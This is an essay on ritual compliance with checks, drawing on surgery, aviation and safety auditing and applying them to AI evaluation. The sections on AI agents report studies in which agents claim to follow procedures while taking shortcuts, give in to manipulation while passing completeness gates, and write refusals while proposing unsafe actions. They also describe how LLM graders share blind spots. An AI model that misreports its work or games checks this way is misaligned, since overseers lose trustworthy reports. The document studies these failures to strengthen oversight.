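Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports an objection from the surgeon Atul Gawande, a co-author of the 2009 study. He said the Ontario researchers might have looked at too few operations, at cases that were not complex enough, and too soon after the checklist was introduced. His point about complexity is reasonable, since 61% of the patients did not stay overnight. However, Urbach and colleagues also analyzed emergency operations separately, in which more than 4% of patients died, and found no significant improvement. They found similar results when they used longer and shorter periods.

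Ontario may have had little room to improve. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, noted that Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were already comparable to those that earlier studies had found after its introduction.

Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, thought that the hospitals had not really used the checklist. "It is not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications," he wrote, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* In his view, people have to do what the checklist calls for. He told AHRQ PSNet that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and had at first assumed that something was wrong with the study.

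Leape may well be right, but his explanation needs evidence, because a supporter could use it to explain away any disappointing result. Nobody had watched the Ontario operations to see what the teams did, but researchers have done so elsewhere.

### What teams do when someone watches

Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision section of the checklist every time, but in most of the operations observed, they had checked only 4 of its 13 items.

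*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen hospital, where a nurse ticks off the checklist items on a screen. Staff completed 89% of the items according to the medical records but 47% according to the video, in which no team completed more than 72%. The pause before the first cut typically lasted about 40 seconds. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the missing items silently. However, much of the checklist's purpose is to keep the whole team informed, which a silent check doesn't do.

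In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they used the surgical checklist. Biffl and colleagues had staff at ten hospitals secretly observe 854 operations. Teams nearly always confirmed that they had the right patient and procedure, but they discussed the expected blood loss in only 19% of cases and the anaesthetist's concerns in 39%. The items they completed mostly had a fixed answer, and they tended to skip those that required thinking about the particular patient. Surgeons sometimes had a reasonable excuse, because blood loss hardly matters in a routine hernia repair.

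In most of these failures, people recorded steps they had not performed, which is not ritual compliance. But some of the Colorado observers saw something closer to ritual compliance. In 9% of their reports they wrote that most of the team did not pay attention, and in 4% that the team was "just going through the motions".

According to Periop Leader, researchers analysed 591 operations and distinguished adherence to checklist items from fidelity, meaning purposeful completion. Adherence was about 96% whether or not the operation had delays, while fidelity was 77.1% in operations with delays and 80.5% in those without. Lower fidelity in delayed operations is what we would expect if understanding matters, but the gap is small, and a chaotic day could cause both delays and careless checks. The study also looked only at delays, mostly from missing or faulty equipment, rather than injuries.

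Urbach and colleagues discuss a Dutch hospital where the difference was much larger. Staff there completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by about three quarters among patients whose teams completed it fully, and did not fall among the rest. But teams were least likely to finish the checklist in emergencies and with the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway.

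Hospitals can get staff to use a checklist more fully. After poor results with the original version, a children's hospital adapted the checklist with the staff who had to use it and settled who should do what. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, reports that adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. This is encouraging, but higher adherence does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, and Ontario's hospitals also had excellent adherence figures.

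### Training the team

The US Veterans Health Administration trained its surgical teams to brief one another before operations, discuss them afterwards and speak up about problems. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 of its hospitals that had done the training with 34 that had not yet started. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others.

This study had the comparison group that the 2009 study lacked. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned, so those that trained early may have differed in other ways. The training also included checklists, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from better teamwork. Urbach and colleagues observe that every study with a large effect, except the 2009 study, combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists.

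When they wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues published a trial from two Norwegian hospitals, where departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Møller and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2025, consider the benefit to patients clear but acknowledge that some studies have not found it. The checklist probably helps, though less in well-run hospitals than the 2009 study suggested. Nobody has yet shown how much of the benefit depends on people thinking about the items as well as carrying them out.

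### How far surgery is a guide to AI evaluation

The use of antibiotics in surgery shows that a protective step can work when done by rote. The surgical studies are consistent with the claim that information-producing steps cannot work this way, but they do not prove it. The main support for that claim is reasoning about what those steps do.

The problem is, if anything, worse for AI developers than for surgical teams. Many surgical checks produce information that needs almost no interpretation. A nurse who is barely listening will still react when told that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong leg, and the person who has to act is in the same room. A score of 0.58 on a virology test can alarm only people who already know what it means, and it may have to pass through several documents before it reaches someone who can delay a release.

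A surgical checklist also contains more steps that work without understanding. A surgical team that follows it mechanically still gives the antibiotics and puts the monitor on the patient's finger. A developer's evaluations consist almost entirely of steps that produce information, so a team that runs them mechanically gets very little of their value. The team still benefits from its safeguards, perhaps considerably, but it would have had that benefit without running the tests.

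Hospitals can find out whether their checklists work because they perform thousands of operations a year and can measure the death rate. This allowed them to discover that near-perfect compliance had not brought the expected improvement. AI developers release a handful of major models a year and hope never to observe the outcome they are testing for. An AI regulator that collected compliance figures as Ontario did would have no equivalent of a death rate to compare them with.

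Records probably diverge from reality in a different way at an AI company. A nurse can tick a box for a conversation that never happened, but the scores and transcripts from an automated evaluation are harder to produce without running it. An auditor who looked only for missing tests, as the Copenhagen researchers looked for missing items, might find none and would still need to check whether anyone had read the transcripts.

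## How people and AI agents stop checking while completing the check

A person can read every transcript of an evaluation, or look directly at a cockpit switch, and still not take in what is there. Aviation researchers and psychologists have studied how this happens to trained, conscientious people. In 2026, several researchers reported comparable failures in AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

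### The anti-ice item on Flight 90

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 was preparing to leave Washington National Airport in heavy snow. At 3.38 p.m., just after starting the engines, the first officer read "anti-ice" from a checklist and the captain answered "off". The anti-ice system keeps ice from building up in the engine inlets. The crew began takeoff 21 minutes later.

By then ice had probably blocked the pressure probes at the front of both engines, which made the thrust gauges read too high. They showed the correct takeoff setting of 2.04 when the true figure was about 1.70. The first officer said several times that something was wrong, but the captain continued the takeoff. The aircraft stalled, hit a bridge and fell into the frozen Potomac River. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the US aviation regulator's account of the crash, lists 74 deaths on board and four on the bridge.

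The captain correctly answered that the switch was off, but the item could help only if the pilots compared the switch with the weather. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1982), he seems to have answered without hesitation, and neither pilot discussed the conditions. They talked about ice for much of the wait that followed, and the first officer called deicing "a losing battle", but they never returned to the switch, and the item was not on the taxi and takeoff checklist. The investigators concluded that the failure to use engine anti-ice was a direct cause of the crash. Their simulations showed that the aircraft could have climbed with full takeoff thrust, even with snow on its wings.

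Habit is the obvious explanation, though the NTSB did not mention it. The captain had done much of his flying in the southern United States, where "off" is usually the right answer. In about 1,100 hours as a captain, he had taken off or landed in icing weather only eight times. The NTSB suggested instead that the crew may have lacked winter experience, understanding of the engines and adequate training.

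The captain may have had a reason for his answer, since the flight manual told pilots to treat snow as wet, and therefore as an icing condition, above 30°F, and it was 24°F. The investigators thought that the slippery ground and the snow sticking to the wings should have outweighed the temperature rule, and they found no evidence that the crew had considered the question at all. Inexperience could easily have reinforced habit, since a pilot who rarely encounters ice rarely needs to give a different answer. Revised manuals later required anti-ice on the ground whenever it was 50°F or colder with visible moisture, which left much less to the pilots' judgement.

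### How an answer becomes automatic

In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) tried to explain why pilots misuse checklists, observing 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline and interviewing 15 pilots from seven airlines. In their account, a pilot who performs the same check many times builds a mental model of it. The model makes the check faster and less tiring, but it can also make the pilot see what they expect instead of what is there. A pilot may look at a flap handle set to zero, see it at five because it is normally at five by then, and call out "flaps five".

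Many of the pilots said they had made this kind of mistake. Nearly all agreed that the checklist often became a "sing-song" routine, as some called it, in which they replied from memory.

In a cockpit recording made before Delta Flight 1141 left Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, one crew member called "flaps" and another answered "fifteen fifteen green light" in less than a second, which suggests the reply came from memory. The flaps were not extended, and the aircraft crashed just after takeoff. Degani and Wiener sensibly advise pilots to state a control's actual setting instead of "set" or "checked", because the vaguer words are too easy to say without looking. But the Delta crew member did state a setting. With enough repetition, people can recite a specific answer as automatically as a vague one.

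Habit can also override a decision someone has just made. In one incident reported to a NASA safety database, two pilots worked out that a hot day and a heavy load called for flap setting five instead of their usual one. They then set the flaps to one and confirmed "one" on the checklist. The pilot who wrote the report noticed the mistake halfway down the runway.

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) counted such errors, which Degani and Wiener had not tried to do twenty years earlier. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or gave the expected answer when the control was set wrongly.

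Dismukes and Berman suspect that some of these pilots were "looking without seeing". Others may have been remembering setting the control on an earlier flight. The crew or someone else corrected only 18% of all the deviations and 14% of those involving checklists.

Crews probably erred on less than 1% of their opportunities, since one airline's checklists had 197 items and a pilot could get each one wrong in several ways. Berman also had to judge where pilots were looking from their head movements, and had no second observer to check his counts. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. A pilot who answers a checklist item without looking will nearly always be right, and so will learn nothing from the lapse.

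The exceptions can be fatal. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman (2008) considered 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch this. Repeating a check does not necessarily help. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways flight missed a wrongly set pressurisation control during their preflight procedures and again while running two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

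### Why people miss rare problems

Even someone who is really looking may miss a problem because it is rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to search for targets in images and varying how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports their main result: people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30% when targets appeared in 1%.

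Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners too. These professionals look for targets even rarer than those in Wolfe's experiments. Wolfe's review of his field, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives a rate of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

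One explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target. Up to a point this is reasonable. Suppose that a weapon is present in a proportion *p* of bags. A screener who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should raise the alarm only if the image is more likely to come from a bag with a weapon than from one without by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

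If half the bags contain weapons and both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the factor is 99, so a miss would have to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to bring it back to 1. Missing a weapon probably is that bad, but people who have just seen a hundred harmless bags don't seem to search as if it were.

People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. Eye-tracking research summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. A study from June 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes the misses to lapses of attention instead. The explanations are compatible, and under all of them the searcher honestly reports finding no target.

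The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to slow down. Only one remedy, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

Participants in these experiments searched images, which is a different task from reading transcripts of AI models. But an evaluator works under similar conditions when reading hundreds of transcripts from a model whose predecessors all behaved acceptably. A rare failure is far more informative than another pass, as Rappaport's use of information theory implies, but it is also the result a tired reader is most likely to overlook.

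### When an agent completes the form

Giving repetitive work to language models might seem safer because they do not get bored in the way that people do. *Evaluation Theater*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested a safeguard that developers often use with AI agents, an automatic gate that accepts an answer only if it is complete and in the right format. Developers use completeness as a stand-in for good judgement because it is much easier to measure.

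The experiment simulated a security team's workflow, in which eight leading models gave verdicts. Models changed their verdicts in 193 trials, 144 times for a legitimate reason and 49 times because they gave in to social engineering. The gate checked whether the model had addressed all the evidence. All 193 changed verdicts got a perfect score for completeness, and the gate blocked none of them.

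If a gate lets everything through, passing it doesn't show which verdicts to trust. Some of the models had written down their suspicions in the required format before changing the verdict anyway. People who comply ritually do much the same, filling in every field properly and recording the warning sign without acting on it.

The experiment was small and its setting was artificial. If the 49 manipulated trials were independent, zero blocks would still be compatible with a gate that stops up to about 6% of such cases. The experiment also does not show that every completeness check is useless, since a gate may still catch answers with parts missing. But the models' written output contained evidence of manipulation that the gate did not use. When the researchers used that output to compare a randomly chosen manipulated verdict with a randomly chosen legitimate one, their index ranked the pair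 correctly about 93% of the time.

Requiring an answer in every field can produce bad answers. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested 11 models from eight companies and scored 67,221 records. An instruction to always give an answer was enough to make eight of the 11 models invent answers to questions they otherwise identified as unanswerable. A reporting template with no option for "we could not tell" might have the same effect on an agent that writes up test results.

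Even a refusal can be a formality. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* describes agents that wrote a proper refusal while still proposing the unsafe action. An evaluation that scored only the written refusal would count these agents as safe.

### What agents say and what their logs record

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what agents said about following a procedure with the software's log of what they did. The main task was to check 50 files by opening them one at a time, but the agents also had a tool that could process them all in a single batch. Shin defined the compliance gap as the percentage of sessions in which the agent said it would follow the procedure, minus the percentage in which it did.

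In the first experiment, six models each did the task ten times under four different wordings. The table gives the average rate at which they followed the procedure, in per cent.

| Model | Default wording | Explicit ban on batch reading | Deadline tomorrow | Appeal to a senior auditor's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
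| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

With the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any session, although overall the models had agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times and took the shortcut every time.

This is the study's headline result, but other results in the table complicate it. When the instruction explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly that wording ruled out the shortcut. Mentioning a deadline raised average compliance to about 75%, compared with 66% under the explicit ban, which is odd if the models were only taking the easiest route.

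Other experiments in the study, which covered 2,031 sessions, help narrow down the cause. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to 75%. A single corrective message fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that used the default wording. Compliance also varied greatly with the task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked, but they masked personal data before analysing it in only 4% of sessions, even though that task offered no batch tool.

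Shin attributes this to training. Developers often train models by rewarding the responses that people prefer, and people can see a well-written reason but not a skipped step. The results fit this explanation, although the study did not vary how the models were trained. Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable under such training, but the proof shows only that a reward for text alone cannot distinguish an agent that follows the procedure from one that only claims to. Concluding that training will produce the second kind requires the further assumption that shortcuts are easier or more natural for the model.

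Another of Shin's proofs limits how well anyone can detect the gap by reading. Let *y* be the agent's text and *b* its behaviour. A reader can at best estimate the average behaviour that goes with such a text, E[*b* | *y*], and cannot recover the remainder, *b* − E[*b* | *y*]. If honest and dishonest sessions end in the same words, no reader can tell them apart. The proof does not show how large the remainder is in practice. In *Evaluation Theater*, manipulation left enough traces in the text to be useful, but an agent's failure to open a file may leave none.

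Shin tested whether people could tell from a session's text alone whether the agent had complied. Nine non-experts read 29 matched pairs of sessions, and their majority verdict missed all 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. AI judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. An automatic check of the logs was at least 95% accurate, but on a simpler two-way classification.

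The study has one author and used models from 2024 and 2025, so its exact rates are weak evidence about the systems developers use now. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes a benchmark from June 2026 whose results suggest the problem persists. The benchmark checks agents' full records of tool use against rules drawn from regulations. Some of the most successful agents still broke procedure, and strong success under pressure often came with a sharp drop in compliance.

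An agent that claims to have read files it never opened has skipped the check and misreported it, which differs from ritual compliance. But a developer who accepts the report may turn it into ritual compliance. Suppose an agent is required to read 500 evaluation transcripts one by one, but instead runs a script over them and reports that it found nothing worrying. Its managers could then sincerely record a completed review, much as the Copenhagen hospital's medical records listed checks by surgical teams that the video did not show.

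### Which human still understands the result?

AI models can now run an evaluation, grade the answers and draft the report. A person with authority may still approve the release in the usual way, but that person may know the results only from one model's summary of another model's grades.

In its system card, Anthropic warned readers that it doubted the automatic marking of its DNA screening test. It could give that warning because people there understood the biology well enough to distrust the scores. If nobody had, the card would have reported the same scores without the warning.

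Some results also need interpretation that a grade doesn't provide. When a model helps with something harmful, Anthropic wants to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two call for different safeguards. Its researchers consider what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had and, with caution, what it wrote in its reasoning. A grader can accurately mark both cases "fail", but a team that reads only the grades would not know which safeguard to build.

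Financial auditors could face a similar change. In *Auditability in the digital age* (2026), Michael Power, who has long studied auditing, argues that auditing has to become algorithmic because the companies under audit now run on algorithms. He accepts that this may be much more efficient, but fears that the audit will become one more app attached to the client's own systems and its evidence will no longer be independent. At the extreme, algorithms would check algorithms, and the human auditor would be a "de-skilled" curator of models that nobody can fully understand. Power offers these ideas as provocations for other scholars to investigate, not as findings about current audits.

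Pilots already show a mild form of this dependence. At the airlines that Dismukes and Berman studied, pilots had to call out "one thousand feet to go" before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude, as a check on the autopilot. The aircraft also sounded a chime at that point, and pilots missed the call about a third of the time, often because they spoke only after hearing it. The chime is very reliable, but it may not sound if someone has set up the automation wrongly, which is when the pilot's independent call would matter.

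*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes a stronger objection to AI graders. It argues that when one language model judges another, the verdict is the same kind of thing as the answer it is judging, so the validation is circular. This seems to prove too much, since people check one another's work all the time. What matters is whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a proportion *m* of the problems, and their misses have correlation *r*, then both will miss a proportion

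*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If each checker misses 10% of problems (*m* = 10%), two independent checkers would together miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 5.5%, and with identical blind spots the second checker would catch nothing the first had missed. A model and a grader with similar training could plausibly share many blind spots, as the Helios crew's repeated checks of the same panel did.

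It can help to give the grader evidence besides the other model's account, such as by letting it run the code or inspect the log. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from single models that read an answer and score it to groups of agents that use tools to verify it. Shin's results also suggest that extra evidence helps. However, the team still needs someone who can tell whether the verification tested the right thing.

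### Can automation free people to think?

Defenders of automation can argue that people were never good at the repetitive part of checking, and evidence from cockpits offers some support. Boorman (2001) explains that Boeing developed electronic checklists for its 777 mainly to prevent the errors crews make with paper ones, and that they can also save time and mental effort. A computer can keep track of unfinished items after an interruption, while a pilot using a paper card has to remember where they stopped. Dismukes and Berman also recommend such systems but warn that automation can make pilots complacent.

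The best version of the argument for AI evaluations uses the research on rare targets. Suppose three transcripts in every thousand contain something alarming. If Wolfe's result for images carried over, a person who reads them all might miss 30% of the alarming ones. Now suppose a model first picks out a handful of suspicious transcripts, about half of which are alarming. A person who reads only those, slowly, might miss just 7% of the alarming ones among them.

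The benefit depends on what share of the alarming transcripts the filter picks out. If it picks out 95%, the person and the filter together find about 88%, compared with 70% for the person alone. If it picks out 80%, they find about 74%, which is only slightly better. Below about 75%, the developer would do better without the filter. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would need its own figures before it could say that the filter had made its reviewers more effective.

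To measure what the filter misses, somebody has to read transcripts it did not select. If the filter catches 80% of the alarming transcripts, only about one in 1,700 unselected transcripts would contain anything alarming, so the reader would face a much harder version of the task the filter was meant to remove. The reader would also need to recognise the problem on sight, which is a hard skill to maintain when they normally see only grades and summaries.

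## How organisations come to reward the performance of a check

An organisation that rewards people for carrying out a check, but never examines whether the check works, is harder to correct than a pilot who answers a checklist item without looking. The pilot is breaking the airline's rules, and an observant colleague may correct the mistake. Sociologists have studied how organisations come to reward checks in this way since the 1930s, often in government offices, schools and nursing homes. More recently, safety researchers have described something similar in industry and hospitals.

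### Why outsiders settle for evidence of activity

Organisations start to reward the performance of a check because safety itself is hard to measure. A factory manager can count the goods shipped but not the accidents that precautions prevented. Deaths are easy to count, but they are too rare on any one site to show much about its safety. Suppose that one site has a 2% chance of a fatal accident each year and another has a 0.4% chance. The first will go ten years without a death about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and the second about 96% of the time (0.996¹⁰). Ten years without a death therefore barely helps a regulator to tell them apart.

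Regulators, insurers and customers want reassurance, so they ask for things a manager can show them, such as training records, inspection reports and audits. A manager who can produce these gets the permit or the contract, and the staff who prepare them get a budget. None of these rewards depends on whether the inspections prevent accidents, so the inspections can continue for years without preventing any. A manager who stopped the inspections because he thought they were useless would have less to show at the next audit, and would take the blame if an accident followed.

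*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes two things that outsiders confuse. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as writing procedures. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Organisations find it extremely difficult to show that they are preventing injuries, so they offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is mainly a performance, although it may also prevent some injuries. They call it a performance because it has an audience, and the people doing it need not be pretending.

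### Rules that become ends

Rae and Provan's account concerns what an organisation shows to outsiders. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton had described a change in the people inside, which he called the displacement of goals. An office needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and promotes those who do. The officials come to value following the rules for its own sake, and then cannot adapt when a case comes up that the rules were not written for.

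Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. Officials ruled that he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, because he had been in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. The officials applied the residence rule correctly, though nobody had designed it to exclude people like him.

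In an earlier essay, Merton had used the word "ritualism" for giving up on a goal while keeping to the approved means of pursuing it. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite applied this idea to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), a study of nursing homes in the United States, England and Australia. They define regulatory ritualism as keeping up the accepted ways of securing a regulatory goal while losing focus on the goal itself. Inspectors can do this as well as homes. An inspector checks that every resident has a care plan, the home makes sure that every resident has one, and both can be satisfied without anyone asking whether the residents are well looked after.

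More detailed rules do not necessarily help. American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards to apply, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad ones. The Braithwaites argued that the Australians reached more consistent judgements, partly because inspectors cannot give hundreds of standards equal attention and end up checking the ones they happen to notice.

### Ceremony and decoupling

John Meyer and Brian Rowan showed that an organisation can keep up an ineffective procedure even if its managers, unlike Merton's officials, remember the goal. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because society regards them as proper. These make an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money and support whether or not its work improves. In one of their examples, an employer must send a sick worker to a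 physician who uses accepted procedures, and it matters less whether the treatment works.

Such ceremonies can get in the way of practical work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means letting daily work differ from what the official structure prescribes. Organisations also avoid inspecting the work closely, since an inspection might reveal the difference. Managers and staff instead assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

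In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when people don't do what a rule requires, as when an operating team records a safety briefing it never held. In means–ends decoupling, they do what is required but it doesn't achieve its purpose, as when the team holds every briefing and it makes no difference to the patient. Ritual compliance is a form of means–ends decoupling.

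Bromley and Powell argued that means–ends decoupling, in which organisations follow rules that achieve little, was becoming more common. Outsiders were getting better at checking whether organisations followed their own rules, so ignoring a rule had become risky, while following an ineffective one remained safe, especially where results are hard to measure. They based this on a review of other people's research and did not count cases over time. If they are right, a regulator could make matters worse without realising it. A developer that had been skipping a promised evaluation might respond to stricter enforcement by running it faithfully and ignoring the result, which the regulator would record as an improvement.

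Michael Power's *The audit society: Rituals of verification* (1999) is about the people who do the checking. An auditor cannot sit in on every lesson at a school or watch every operation at a hospital, so auditors find out whether the school or hospital has a system for checking itself, and audit that system. Organisations respond by building systems that leave a trail auditors can follow, so auditing changes the work it was meant to observe. Power also noticed that when an audit misses a scandal, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether audits can do what they expect.

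In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power returned to three weaknesses that critics had found in this argument. It relied too much on Britain, did not explain the mechanism that keeps the audit society going, and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect. Someone who studies only empty audits cannot learn how often audits become empty or how useful ones differ. Power's answer is a model, published in 2021, of how an audit trail takes shape inside an organisation. The model may supply the missing mechanism, but it cannot by itself show how common the problem is. Much of the evidence on this subject has the same sampling problem, because researchers and official inquiries tend to study cases where something has gone wrong.

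### What safety professionals do

Provan, Rae and Dekker studied the everyday work of safety professionals in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019). They interviewed 12 middle-ranking and senior professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher observed more than 240 hours of work. They sorted the work into four categories: demonstrating safety to others, building shared commitment to it, administering rules and systems, and physically making the work less dangerous.

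They found no work by the safety professionals that was aimed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals mostly did the other three kinds of work and often could not say what a particular task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims took priority.

The missing objectives are the most relevant result for ritual compliance, since people who cannot say what a task is for are unlikely to notice when it stops working. However, the sample of 12 is small, and the four categories came from Rae and Provan's own theory, so the study did not test that theory independently. The absence of physical safety work is also less alarming than it sounds, because engineers and supervisors may have been fitting guards and repairing ladders while the safety professionals did paperwork.

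Rae and Provan do not think organisations should simply stop doing safety work that fails to prevent injuries, because it helps people make sense of safety when they cannot be certain of it. An organisation that did no such work would also be unable to convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and they would not let it keep operating. This explains well why safety work survives, and it may also justify the work in a hospital, since patients would suffer if the hospital closed. It justifies such work much less for a new AI model. If evaluations cannot show that the model is safe, the developer can delay its release, and outsiders may be better off unconvinced.

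Research on workplace safety audits suggests how checks lose their purpose. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) describes Australian audits in which employers produce paperwork just for the audit, pursue the score instead of the safety it is meant to measure, and leave workers out of the process. Some auditors also lack skill or independence. The pursuit of scores fits Merton's account of goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end in itself. However, a list of failures cannot show how often they occur.

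An audit score is also hard to interpret. *A descriptive study of the OHS management auditing methods* examined 17 methods of auditing occupational health and safety (OHS) in Ontario's public sector. The methods varied widely, and some auditors departed from international standards. The researchers concluded that further work was needed to establish whether the methods were reliable (whether two auditors would agree) and valid (whether a higher score meant a safer workplace).

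Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, asks why auditing may have done less for workplace safety in New Zealand than people hoped. People there are twice as likely to be killed at work as Australians and seven times as likely as people in the United Kingdom. These figures show that New Zealand has a problem, but they are weak evidence about audits, because the countries have different industries and nobody knows how many people would have died without the audits.

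### A sea of green

Rewards and punishments can change what people record on hospital wards. In *Opportunities to enhance ward audit*, Sykes, Thomson and colleagues (2021) studied four National Health Service organisations in England, with about 4,750 beds between them. They interviewed 32 staff, observed 25 hours of work and analysed 44 documents.

Every month, each ward reported how well it had followed certain procedures, such as writing down when a patient's catheter went in. Managers saw the results colour-coded red, amber or green. At three of the four organisations, ward staff collected the data from their own patients' notes.

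A red or amber result brought trouble, which staff described with words like "kick", "slap" and "whipping". A missing result brought trouble too. The pressure passed from the director of nursing to the matrons, who each oversaw several wards, and from them to the ward managers. One ward manager admitted sometimes answering yes when the true answer was no, and called the audit a waste of time. The same manager told staff off for not washing their hands but did not mark them down for it, so the audit record was false.

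Senior staff received audit results that several of them called a "sea of green", and many did not believe them. A matron who saw the notes of patients transferred from other wards thought those wards' near-perfect scores were impossible, and a director of nursing said that results that look too perfect probably aren't right. Yet managers queried only the red and amber results. Outside regulators knew about the audit but did not receive its results.

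The matron told the researchers that if the audit stopped, she expected no direct effect on patients and some relief among staff, but the organisation would lose its evidence for outsiders that it was monitoring quality. Her answer is close to Rae and Provan's theory. The audit also took time that nurses could have spent on patients. At one site, interviewing five patients and checking five sets of notes took more than five hours, and the researchers saw a patient in the opposite bed ask for help without getting it.

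The ward managers who entered false answers were misreporting, which is different from ritual compliance. The people above them came closer to ritual compliance, because they received, colour-coded and filed results that few of them trusted. Much of the most candid testimony comes from one ward manager, and the researchers did not watch senior managers deliver the criticism that staff feared. But people at several levels, from the ward to the director's office, independently doubted the figures.

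Auditing clinical care can still improve it. Sykes and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in which audit with feedback typically improved care by 4.3 percentage points, with the middle half of the results ranging from 0.5 to 16 points. It seemed to work best when performance had been poor to begin with and when the feedback offered solutions as well as scores, whereas the ward audits offered no solutions.

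### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air on its way to a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but within minutes the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

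The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) nearly two years later. He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air through a bay in the fuselage. The manufacturers had fitted that duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each change made a fire more likely. Quite possibly the aircraft was working as designed on the day of the accident and no part of it broke before the fire.

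The Ministry of Defence had recently paid £400,000 for a safety case that should have identified this danger. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

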